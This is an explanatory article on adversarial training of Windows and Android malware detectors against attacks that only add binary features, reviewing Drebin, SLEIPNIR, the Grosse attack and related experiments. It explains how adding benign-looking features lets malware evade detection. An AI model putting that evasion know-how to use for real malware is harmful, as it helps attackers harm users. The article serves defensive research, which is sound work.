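# Adversarial training of malware detectors on binary features that attackers can only add

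## What is an addition-only attack on a malware detector?

A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign. Many detectors are static, meaning they inspect a file without running it. They check which features from a fixed list the file has, such as importing a particular Windows function or requesting a particular Android permission. They record the results in a binary feature vector, which has one position per feature, set to 1 if the program has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses this vector to decide whether the program is malicious.

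In an addition-only attack, the attacker changes some of the 0s in a malware sample's feature vector to 1s and leaves every 1 in place. In practice, the attacker adds harmless-looking content to the program. An altered sample that the detector classifies as benign is an adversarial example. One defence is to train the detector on altered malware, but how much evasion this prevents is an open question.

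### From a program to a list of 0s and 1s

A Windows program relies on functions supplied by the operating system for much of its work, such as writing files or opening network connections, and its executable file lists the functions it imports. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) found 22,761 distinct function calls in a corpus of 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows files. They represented each file as a vector with 22,761 positions, with a 1 for each function present and a 0 for each one absent. The vector doesn't record how a program uses a function, so a program that writes one file and a program that overwrites a whole disk can both have a 1 in the same position.

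For Android, many researchers use the features that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Drebin*. Four of the eight feature sets come from the manifest, the file that describes an app to the system. They cover the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages ("intents") it listens for. The other four come from the app's code and cover calls that Android restricts, the permissions those calls actually use, calls often found in malware, and network addresses. Together the sets hold about 545,000 features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) counted more than 310,000 network addresses among them and found that the average malicious app in the Drebin collection has only 62 features. Nearly all of an app's feature vector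 is therefore 0s, which leaves an attacker many features to add.

### Why additions can hide malware

The original Drebin classifier is linear. During training each feature receives a weight, and the malware score of an app is the sum of the weights of the features it has. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the app. Among the largest contributions that Arp and colleagues list for one family of malware that sends expensive text messages are 1.12 for a call that sends a message and 0.84 for the permission to do so. Features more typical of benign apps can get negative weights, and these are what the attacker exploits. Here is an invented detector with five features and a threshold of 1.0:

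| Feature | Weight | Original malware | After two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests permission to send text messages | +1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the phone's identity number | +0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains an address known from other malware | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Declares a home-screen widget | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests permission to set the wallpaper | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | 2.0 (malware) | 0.4 (benign) |

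Adding only the widget brings the score to 1.1, and adding only the wallpaper permission brings it to 1.3, both still above the threshold. With both additions, the detector misses the app, even though the app still sends its messages and both suspicious features are still in the vector.

The original sample scored 2.0 partly because it lacked features with negative weights, which would have lowered the sum. Arp and colleagues saw this effect in their detector's false alarms, many of which were benign apps that used text messaging and showed very little ordinary benign behaviour to offset it. They also acknowledged that an attacker might lower the score by adding benign features to malware, and suggested that frequent retraining could limit the harm.

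A neural network computes many sums instead of one. In the networks of Grosse and colleagues, each neuron in the first layer has its own weight for every feature. It adds up the weights of the features present, adds a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The network ends with two numbers, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to 1. The network then picks the class with the higher probability. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used the same kind of network with three layers of 300 neurons.

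Neural networks are still vulnerable to additions. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that the first layer still sums over the features present, and they describe two ways additions can defeat it. An added feature with a negative weight can pull a neuron's total below zero, so that the neuron outputs nothing and its evidence of malice is lost. Many small additions can also accumulate in neurons that push the verdict towards benign. When they attacked a Grosse-type network, neurons that on average raise the malware score went from being active in 28% of cases to 13%. Unlike in a linear model, the effect of an addition depends on which other features are present, so the attacker has to search for a good combination.

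The problem persists in newer detectors. Herzog and colleagues tested a range of them on Drebin features from 30 months of apps. An attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could only add features got at least 95.7% of the detected malware classified as benign by every detector they compared against, except one at 64.4% and those built so that adding features cannot lower the score.

### The addition-only rule

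The usual reason for only adding features is that the malware has to keep working. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) gives the example of the Windows function WriteFile. Without it, the program can no longer write files, which may break the malware. Adding an import that the program never calls should not break it. On Android, Grosse and colleagues chose additions to the manifest because each takes only one extra line and leaves the code unchanged. In the example above, deleting the permission to send text messages would lower the score to 0.8, but the malware could then no longer earn its author money.

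The addition-only rule is an assumption about attackers. Herzog and colleagues adopt it and leave feature removal out of scope, although they say it is feasible.

Let x be the binary feature vector of a malware sample. The allowed set S(x) contains every binary vector of the same length that has a 1 wherever x has a 1. For example, if x is [1,0,0], then S(x) consists of [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. If x is [0,1,1], then S(x) consists of [0,1,1] and [1,1,1]. The set always includes x itself, since the attacker may add nothing. The attacker can leave each absent feature at 0 or change it to 1, but cannot change the present features, so the size of S(x) is 2 to the power of the number of absent features. This gives 2² = 4 vectors in the first example and 2¹ = 2 in the second.

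For real feature vectors, the allowed set is too large to check in full. A Drebin app with 62 features lacks about 545,000 others, so the number of vectors in its allowed set has more than 160,000 digits. Attackers and defenders therefore have to use searches that may miss the worst case.

Experiments usually narrow the set further with an attack budget, which limits how many features the attacker may add or how much searching the attacker may do. Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 additions, all from the manifest. A vector in S(x) may not correspond to an actual program, so Herzog and colleagues treat attacks that edit the vector directly as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. In their experiments, the additions represent code fragments from benign apps, and adding a fragment also adds any other features it contains.

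The rule applies only to malware. Grosse and colleagues and Al-Dujaili and colleagues both note that the developer of a benign program doesn't want it flagged, so both groups leave benign samples unchanged in their attacks and defences.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows all the model's weights and can calculate how each addition would change the score. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Hu and Tan argue that the black-box case is the realistic one because detectors usually run inside antivirus products or on a company's servers. Their attacker still knows what kind of features the detector uses and can submit programs and read the verdicts.

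Black-box attackers vary widely in what they know. The weakest attacker in the comparison by Herzog and colleagues knows nothing about the features and adds code fragments at random until the verdict changes. Stronger ones know the feature list, and some can also see how the score changes with each addition. The white-box case is the most informative for judging a defence, because an attacker with less knowledge and the same permitted moves cannot do better than the best white-box attack. However, a weak white-box search may still find less than a persistent search that sees only the model's outputs.

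### How to count evasion

The standard measures for a detector are calculated from four counts: malware caught, malware missed, benign programs flagged, and benign programs passed. Arp and colleagues report that Drebin detects 94% of malware and flags 1% of benign apps. The table applies these rates to two imaginary app collections, each with 100 malicious apps.

| Measure | Meaning | 900 benign apps | 9,900 benign apps |
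|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | share of benign programs flagged | 1% | 1% |
| False negative rate | share of unaltered malware missed | 6% | 6% |
| Recall | share of malware caught | 94% | 94% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | 91% | 49% |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93% | 64% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the larger collection it raises 99 false alarms and 94 correct ones, so precision and F1 fall sharply. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of malware, and a small rise in the false positive rate can do more harm in use than one might expect.

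These measures describe an attack only when they are computed on altered malware. The basic measure for attacks is the evasion rate, the share of malware samples that the detector classifies as benign. On unaltered malware, it equals the false negative rate. Grosse and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues instead divide by the number of samples that the detector caught before the attack. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 samples without any attack, and additions then hide 45 of the other 90. The attack has succeeded on 50% of the previously detected malware, but the evasion rate over all 100 samples is 55%. Hu and Tan report the share of malware still detected.

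### Good words, retraining and adversarial training

The idea was studied on spam filters before it was applied to malware. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to their messages. They tested two filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Both filters summed the weights of a message's words and compared the total with a threshold, as Drebin's classifier does with features. Words common in legitimate mail had negative weights, so adding them lowered the total.

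Without any access to the filters, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 112 well-chosen words against one filter and 149 against the other. After sending about 60,000 to 70,000 test messages, the spammer needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively. The filter that could be evaded with 9 words was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, an early sign that accuracy and resistance to evasion are separate properties. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained random words that they had become an indicator of spam.

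Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and studied how an attacker could probe a classifier to learn enough to attack it.

The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filters with attacked spam among the examples. In their test, the retrained filters blocked practically as much attacked spam as the old ones had blocked before any attack. But they did not test the retrained filters against spammers who had compiled new word lists for them. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Retraining may also make a filter less precise. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words in spam biased a filter towards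 calling messages spam, and its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other.

Retraining in this sense uses a fixed batch of altered malware. Grosse and colleagues trained a network, generated altered malware against it, and continued training with those samples labelled as malicious. They did this once, with 20, 100 or 250 altered samples, and said that ideally one would repeat the process with new samples for each new network.

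Adversarial training makes that repetition part of training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained their network on groups of 16 programs. For each group, they first searched for additions that made its malware harder for the current network to detect, then adjusted the network's weights using the altered malware and the unaltered benign programs. They repeated the search on the next group with the updated network.

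In the five-feature example, retraining on a batch of malware with widgets and wallpaper permissions could raise those two weights to zero, which would stop that trick from working. But a real detector has thousands of other features, and an attacker can look for new ones with negative weights as soon as the retrained model is in use. Adversarial training instead runs that search repeatedly before the detector is released, so its value depends on whether the search finds the additions that a later attacker will find.

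## How does adversarial training work when features can only be switched on?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues built the search for additions into the training objective. They took the approach from Madry and colleagues, who used it to train image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Malware needs different search methods, because a pixel can change by a small amount while an import is either present or absent.

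### The min-max objective

A network's loss on a program measures how wrong its answer is. Al-Dujaili and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network rates a malware sample 90% likely to be malicious, the loss is 0.11. If it rates the sample 10% likely, the loss is 2.3. The network misses the sample when that probability falls below 50%, which is when the loss passes 0.69. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, together called θ, to make the average loss as small as possible.

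To train against additions, the researchers replace the loss of each malware sample x with the highest loss anywhere in its allowed set S(x). Benign programs keep their ordinary loss. For a group of s programs, r of them malicious, the goal becomes:

minimise over θ: (1/s) × [ sum over the r malware samples of max L(θ, x̄, 1) + sum over the s − r benign programs of L(θ, x, 0) ]

L is the loss, the labels 1 and 0 stand for malicious and benign, and the maximum is taken over every vector x̄ in S(x). This is a min-max problem, or saddle-point problem, because the minimisation over weights contains a maximisation over alterations.

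Here are the losses of two invented detectors on the malware vector [1,0,0] and everything an attacker can turn it into:

| Feature vector | Loss of detector A | Loss of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] (unaltered) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| [1,1,0] | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| [1,0,1] | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| [1,1,1] | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training counts only the top row, where A is better. The min-max objective counts only the highest number in each column, which is 2.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so B is better by that measure. An attacker who adds both missing features evades A, which gives the altered malware only an 8% probability of being malicious. B gives the unaltered malware a lower probability of being malicious than A does, but it detects all four versions of the malware.

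### What an exact search would guarantee

Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The maximum inside the objective complicates this, because changing the weights can also change which alteration is worst.

Danskin's theorem lets the trainer find the worst alteration, hold it fixed, and compute the ordinary gradient there. A small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. For example, detector A's worst vector, [1,1,1], has a loss of 2.5, and the next highest loss is 0.3. After a tiny change in the weights, [1,1,1] is still the worst vector, so a change that lowers its loss also lowers the maximum. If two alterations tied for worst, the argument would be weaker, because a step that lowers one loss might raise the other.

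The theorem also assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, but these networks have kinks where a neuron's output reaches zero. Al-Dujaili and colleagues rely on the work of Madry and colleagues, whose training on images worked despite the kinks and inexact searches.

An inexact search can still fail badly. Suppose that the search on detector A stops at [1,0,1], with a loss of 0.3. The next training step lowers that loss but may leave the loss at [1,1,1] unchanged, or even raise it. The training record would still look good. Any loss that a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low adversarial loss can mean either a robust network or a poor search. Similarly, the evasion rate under a particular attack in tests is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

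In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) described many defences against evasion as heuristics that lacked both theoretical guarantees and effectiveness. They designed their own training framework to encourage convergence guarantees.

### The SLEIPNIR training loop

SLEIPNIR, the framework of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, starts from random weights and trains on one small group of programs at a time. For each group, it runs the search, called the inner maximizer, against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights once. It repeats this cycle until training converges.

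Any search that returns a vector from S(x) can serve as the inner maximizer, so the researchers compared several in the same training loop. Each search compares the altered vector with the original and returns whichever has the higher loss. The network therefore trains on unaltered malware only when the search finds no alteration that raises the loss.

The quality of the search also affects which version of the network the researchers keep. They choose the weights with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. In the code released by the MIT research group behind the paper (ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection*, 2018), the malware part of that loss is either the loss on unaltered malware or the loss on malware altered by the same inner maximizer used for training, whichever is higher. If the maximizer fails to find a weakness during training, it will therefore probably fail to find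 it during validation too.

### Four ways to search for additions

The inner maximizers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the features instead of the weights. A real program either has a feature or lacks it, but this gradient exists because the network can also compute a loss for fractional inputs such as 0.02. A positive entry for a feature means that raising its value slightly would raise the loss and make the malware look more benign. The gradient only estimates the effect of small changes, so switching a feature from 0 to 1 may have a different effect.

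Suppose a malware sample has the vector [1,0,0,0,0] and the gradient of its loss is [−0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3]. Adding feature 2, 3 or 4 looks useful to the attacker, and adding feature 5 looks counterproductive. Removing feature 1 also looks useful, but the attacker can only add features.

#### Gradient-sign steps with rounding

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from attacks on images. It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the points along the way are also valid images. Malware features here are binary, so the only valid points are the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the search move through the inside of the cube for k steps, then round the result to a corner.

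With ε = 0.02, one step turns [1,0,0,0,0] into [0.98, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0]. Feature 5 should go down but stays at 0 because that is the minimum. The method uses only the sign of each gradient, so features 2, 3 and 4 all rise by 0.02, even though the gradient of feature 2 is six times that of feature 4.

Deterministic rounding (dFGSM) turns every value above 0.5 into 1 and every other value into 0. It then applies a logical OR with the original vector, which restores any original feature that was switched off. After one step, rounding would return the original vector, [1,0,0,0,0]. If the signs stayed the same for 50 steps, features 2, 3 and 4 would reach 1 and feature 1 would fall to 0. The OR would restore feature 1, giving [1,1,1,1,0].

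Randomized rounding (rFGSM) draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. After one step, features 2, 3 and 4 would each have a 2% chance of being on. After 50 steps in the same direction, they would certainly be on, as in dFGSM. The two methods differ on features whose gradient changes sign during the search. A feature that rises for 35 steps and then falls for 15 ends at 0.4, so dFGSM always leaves it off, but rFGSM turns it on 40% of the time. Repeated searches with rFGSM can therefore add different combinations of features even when the gradients are the same.

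#### Bit gradient ascent and bit coordinate ascent

The other two methods jump from corner to corner and keep the one with the highest loss among those they visit. Both first score each feature by the estimated benefit of flipping it. This score is the gradient for an absent feature and the negated gradient for a present one, since flipping a present feature would switch it off. In the example, the scores are [0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3].

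Bit gradient ascent (BGA) flips every feature whose score is at least the length of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of features. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

√(0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.09) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87

Dividing by √5 gives a threshold of about 0.39, which is the root-mean-square size of the entries. The entries for features 2 and 3 exceed it, so one step switches those features on and gives [1,1,1,0,0].

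Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips only the feature with the highest score. In the example, it flips feature 2, which gives [1,1,0,0,0]. After each step, both methods compute a new gradient and use OR to restore any original feature they switched off, but they can switch off features they added earlier.

| Method | Result of one step on [1,0,0,0,0] |
|---|---|
| dFGSM | [0.98, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0], which rounds to [1,0,0,0,0] |
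| rFGSM | the same fractions, with a 2% chance each of switching on features 2, 3 and 4 |
| BGA | [1,1,1,0,0] |
| BCA | [1,1,0,0,0] |

The number of steps is the only limit on how many features each method can add in total. BCA adds at most one feature per step, whereas the other three can add thousands if the gradient favours them. Some later work defines the attacker's problem differently. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), for example, the attacker looks for the fewest changes that make the detector classify the malware as benign.

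### The 2018 experiment

The researchers used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files from their Windows corpus, which has 22,761 import features. They based the labels on VirusTotal, which scans each file with many antivirus engines. They labeled a file malicious if more than half of the engines flagged it and benign if none did, and excluded the files in between. They trained on 60% of the files, used 20% for validation, and tested on the remaining 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files.

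Six networks of the same design were trained for 150 passes through the training data. One trained on unaltered programs, four used the inner maximizers, and one used the attack published by Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time to raise the network's benign output. Every search ran for 50 steps. The sign methods used steps of 0.02, so a feature starting at 0 and rising at every step would end at exactly 1.

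Al-Dujaili and colleagues then ran every attack on every network. The table gives the evasion rate over all malware in the test set.

| Training method | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
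| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse attack | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Without adversarial training, four of the five attacks got all but about 11 of the 3,800 malware samples past the network. Training with rFGSM cut the evasion rate to at most 7.0% under the four inner maximizers, close to the 5.7% of malware that this network missed without any attack. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but false alarms rose.

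The Grosse attack, which was not used to train the rFGSM-trained network, still hid 35.0% of the malware from it. That is down from 99.7%, but it is five times the rate under the strongest of the four maximizers. Since every vector that the Grosse attack produces is in the allowed set, the network's true worst case is at least 35.0%. It could be well above that, because an attacker can try several searches on each sample and keep whichever succeeds.

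Each network resists the attack used in its own training, but that is little evidence that it will resist other attacks. Against the dFGSM-trained network, dFGSM left the evasion rate unchanged at 6.4%, while the Grosse attack raised it to 99.2%. dFGSM can switch on very many features at once, so part of the reason may be that the network learned to recognise malware with huge numbers of unusual imports. In the released code, the Grosse attack adds at most 49 features, so the malware it alters would look quite different from those training examples. rFGSM's random rounding produces more varied combinations of features, which fits its better result. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

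The released settings also fix one random seed, and the published table has a single figure for each pairing, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller differences would vary if the researchers retrained the networks. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 7.0% and 35.0%, but it may explain the one between 5.9% and 6.8%.

### Why training with BCA did so little

The BCA-trained network is nearly as easy to evade as the undefended one, except with BCA itself. BCA is also a surprisingly weak attack. It hid 41.7% of malware from the undefended network, while the Grosse attack, which also adds one feature at a time, hid 99.7%. Against the BCA-trained network, BCA hid 7.9% and the Grosse attack hid 98.6%. The BCA-trained network is therefore still vulnerable to well-chosen single additions, which BCA fails to find.

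A likely cause, though only an inference, is how BCA picks a feature. It compares the scores of all features, including those already present in the original malware. If one of those has the highest score, BCA switches it off and the OR operation immediately switches it on again. Because the vector hasn't changed, the next gradient and the next choice are the same, so the search makes no progress for the rest of its 50 steps.

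This could easily happen, because the strongest evidence against a malware sample is often a feature it already has. In the five-feature Android detector from earlier, the permission to send text messages has a weight of +1.2 and the home-screen widget has a weight of −0.9. Removing the permission would help the attacker more than adding the widget, so BCA would pick the permission at every step and never find the two additions that hide this app.

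The public code supports the inference. ALFA-group's version of BCA ranks every feature, and it applies the OR with the original vector after the flip. The version of the Grosse attack in the same file multiplies the gradient by zero for every present feature, so it chooses an absent feature as long as at least one absent feature has a positive gradient.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues point to another difference between the two searches: BCA tries to raise the loss, while the Grosse attack tries to raise the benign output. In the released code, this should not change the ranking of absent features. Let p be the probability that the network gives to "malicious". BCA raises −log p, and the Grosse attack raises log(1 − p), because the network's two outputs are the logarithms of probabilities that sum to 1. For any feature, the two gradients are

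−(1/p) × (change in p) and −(1/(1 − p)) × (change in p).

Each is a positive number times the same quantity, so the two methods put absent features in the same order.

Numerical precision could matter too, because the gradient of the loss becomes tiny when the network is almost certain that a sample is malicious, and a computer may round it to zero. But dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA use the same gradient, and all reached 99.7% against the undefended network. The number of steps doesn't explain the difference either, since BCA and the Grosse attack each make 49 updates in the code.

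The best remaining explanation for the gap between the two attacks is how they treat features that are already present. BCA may stall on an original feature, or it may undo its own additions and alternate between two vectors. The published results don't distinguish between these failures, but BCA can't stall immediately on every sample, because it raised the evasion rate on the undefended network from 8.1% to 41.7%. Counting how often successive steps return to the same vector would show which failure occurs.

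BGA can also stall if no absent feature reaches its threshold. This is much less likely with 22,761 features than with five, and BGA's success against the undefended network suggests that it rarely stalled there.

The stall probably doesn't explain all of the BCA-trained network's weakness. The Grosse-trained network was trained with a search that doesn't stall, and the sign methods still evaded it 69.3% of the time. Training on a few dozen additions seems to give limited protection against an attacker who adds far more. A repaired BCA might train a better network than the original did, but there is little reason to expect it to match rFGSM. Verwer, Nadeem and Hammerschmidt (2020) later reported that GRAMS, a family of searches based on discrete optimization, beat purely gradient-based methods.

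### Blind spots coverage

Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted to judge a network's robustness during training without running every attack. They reasoned that a network has blind spots where it had no training examples, so a search that produces more distinct alterations should leave fewer blind spots. Their "blind spots covering number" is the number of distinct altered vectors that training produces for a malware sample, divided by the size of that sample's allowed set and averaged over the data.

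For 22,761 features, the size of the allowed set is a number with more than 6,000 digits, so this fraction is practically zero for any method. The researchers instead counted the distinct malware vectors during training and divided by the count for ordinary training. They kept the count with a Bloom filter, a compact record of past items in which a new item occasionally registers as an old one. A coverage of 4.0 means four times as many distinct malware vectors as in ordinary training.

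The table compares coverage with the average and highest evasion rates in each row of the results above, excluding the no-attack column.

| Training method | Coverage | Average evasion over five attacks | Highest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| Grosse attack | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% |
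| Ordinary | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% |

Average evasion falls as coverage rises, which agrees with the reported correlation. The highest evasion rate follows the same order except for dFGSM, which has more coverage than the Grosse attack but a much higher maximum. The highest rate, in the last column, is more relevant to a defender who expects attackers to use whatever works best.

There are only six networks here. The measure also has a conceptual weakness, because coverage depends on how many different alterations a search finds, whereas the min-max objective depends only on the worst one. A search that switched on features at random would score very well, even if the current network detected every vector it produced. Al-Dujaili and colleagues themselves note that coverage doesn't capture where the altered vectors lie in relation to benign programs.

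BCA's coverage of 1.0, the same as with no search, could mean that BCA usually stalled and returned the original malware. But there are two other possible explanations in ALFA-group's code.

One concerns how the program checks whether it has already counted a vector. It uses NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to convert the vector to text, then records a short code computed from that text. By default, NumPy abbreviates any array of more than 1,000 entries to its first three and last three, and the released code doesn't change this. Two vectors of 22,761 features would then count as identical unless they differed in at least one of those six positions, so the program could distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 vectors. A trial run on the repository's substitute dataset would not reveal the problem, because that dataset has only eight features and NumPy prints them in full.

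If the published figures came from this version of the code, BCA could have altered many samples without affecting its coverage, since it changes few features and would rarely change any of those six. Methods that switch on many features would be more likely to change one of the six, so coverage might largely reflect how many features a method adds, and its correlation with robustness would need to be reinterpreted.

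The other explanation is the timing of the measurement. The program saves coverage when the network reaches its lowest validation loss. The count stops growing after one pass through the data in ordinary training but can keep growing under an adversarial method, so a network that reached its lowest loss early would get a low figure even if its search worked well. Because of these alternative explanations, the coverage figure adds little to the case for a stall, which rests mainly on the selection rule and on the gap between BCA and the Grosse attack.

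### What the loss-landscape study found

In *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) looked for visible signs of robustness in the ordinary network and the four trained with inner maximizers. They first tracked the loss on a single malware sample at each step of an attack. Each attack method produced a high loss on the ordinary network and a much lower one on the network trained against that method. When rFGSM attacked the network trained against it, the loss rose slightly during the attack, but the changes to the features were too small to survive the final rounding, so the sample ended up unchanged.

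They then ran the attacks on one malware sample, starting from the sample itself and from 200 random points in its allowed set. The networks trained with dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA had losses close to zero under every attack, while the BCA-trained network resisted only BCA. The random starting points make this a somewhat harder test than the evasion matrix, in which every search began from the original malware.

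Huang and colleagues also plotted loss landscapes by moving all of a network's weights along two random directions and recording the average loss at each point on a grid. Other researchers had linked a flat landscape around an ordinary network's weights to good performance on new data, and Huang's team asked whether flatness is also linked to resistance to new attacks.

The networks trained with rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM had flat, smooth landscapes, whether plotted with altered malware from their own training method or from all four methods. The BCA-trained network's landscape was chaotic when plotted with altered malware from all four. The evidence is less clear for BCA's altered malware alone, because the paper's text describes a small bump near the network's weights while a figure caption calls the landscape flat. This matters because a defender who knows only one attack can plot the landscape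 only with that attack's altered malware.

Flatness also failed to rank the three better networks, so the researchers mapped each network's decisions using a self-organizing map, which arranges long feature vectors on a flat grid so that similar vectors lie close together. They coloured the grid by the network's probability of "benign" and marked where the altered malware fell. The rFGSM-trained network had one altered sample near the boundary between malicious and benign, the BGA-trained network about three, and the dFGSM-trained network about seven. For the BCA-trained network, altered malware fell in regions classified as benign with medium to high confidence. Huang and colleagues concluded that the position of altered malware relative to the boundary was more closely associated with robustness than flatness was.

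The researchers based these interpretations on plots of five networks whose ranking they already knew. They also left the Grosse attack out of the plots. With only the four inner maximizers included, the dFGSM-trained network had a flat landscape and only a handful of samples near the boundary, but the Grosse attack had evaded that network 99.2% of the time in the earlier experiment.

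## What did adversarial training do for neural detectors of Android malware?

The Grosse attack, which got past most of the networks in the Windows experiment, was designed for Android. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2016 against networks trained on Drebin features, then tried several defences. One round of retraining changed the evasion rate by a few percentage points, and their figures conflict on whether it helped. Later researchers generated altered malware throughout training and got larger gains, but the gains depended heavily on which attack was used in the test.

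### How the Grosse attack works

The attack computes the derivative of the network's benign output with respect to each feature, which estimates how much adding that feature would help the attacker. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Among the absent features that the attacker may add, pick the one with the largest derivative. If no derivative is positive, give up.
2. Switch that feature on and run the network again.
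3. If the network now classifies the app as benign, stop. Otherwise compute new derivatives and repeat, up to 20 additions.

The attacker may add at most 20 features, all of them manifest features, which make up about 234,000 of the 545,333 features. This limit leaves the altered apps with an ordinary number of features. An average malicious app ends with at most 82, and a quarter of malicious apps have 83 or more before any are added.

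Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, object that these additions may not survive in practice. A defender could strip unused manifest entries before classification, so resistance to this attack may be weak evidence of resistance to a real attacker.

Raising the benign output favours the same additions as raising the training loss, as the comparison with BCA showed, but the two searches can stop at different points. Suppose a network rates a sample 95% likely to be malicious, and two additions lower this to 70% and then 45%. The Grosse attack stops there, with a loss of 0.80, because the network now classifies the sample as benign. Further additions might lower the probability to 1%, with a loss of 4.6, and the min-max objective requires training on that higher-loss version. Training on the attack's output therefore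 uses malware that has only just crossed the decision boundary.

### Evasion before retraining

The Drebin collection has 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Because malware makes up only 4% of the collection, Grosse and colleagues raised its share in each training batch to between 10% and 50%. They tried networks with one to four hidden layers of 10 to 300 neurons and chose two layers of 200 for the defence experiments. The table gives their results for that design, where evasion is the share of previously detected malware that the attack hid.

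| Malware share in training | False negative rate | False positive rate | Evasion | Average additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2% | 0.3% | 78.3% | 11.0 |
| 20% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 63.5% | 13.4 |
| 30% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 40% | 8.1% | 3.2% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
| 50% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 69.4% | 13.5 |

At a 30% malware share, the network missed 9.7% of malware without any attack, and the attack hid 63.1% of the rest, so about 67% of all malware went undetected. Grosse and colleagues wrote that a higher malware share generally lowers evasion, but for this network evasion rose again at shares above 30%. The other designs show no clear pattern either. A network with two layers of 10 neurons went from 55.9% evasion at a 40% share to 84.1% at 50%. Each setting has only one figure, so it is hard to separate the effect of the malware share from chance differences between training runs.

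A replication gives some idea of how large such differences can be. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) rebuilt the network with two layers of 200 neurons and a 30% malware share. The rebuilt network was more accurate than the original on unaltered apps, but the same kind of attack hid 96.7% of the malware from it, compared with 63.1% for the original.

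### Retraining on crafted samples

Grosse and colleagues retrained the network for a single round, using one additional batch that mixed 20, 100 or 250 altered samples with benign apps. They then ran the attack again on the retrained network, which is a fairer test than reusing the samples from training.

For the network with a 30% malware share, training on 100 altered samples lowered evasion from 73% to 67%, but training on 250 raised it to 79%. At a 40% share, evasion fell with 20 or 100 samples but rose to 79% with 250. At a 50% share, only 250 samples helped, lowering evasion from 69% to 68%.

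Even the 6-point improvement is doubtful. It is measured from a starting evasion rate of 73%, but Grosse and colleagues report 63.1% elsewhere for the same network design and malware share. If 63.1% is the right baseline, the best retrained network was easier to evade than the original. The researchers nevertheless concluded that retraining reduced evasion consistently.

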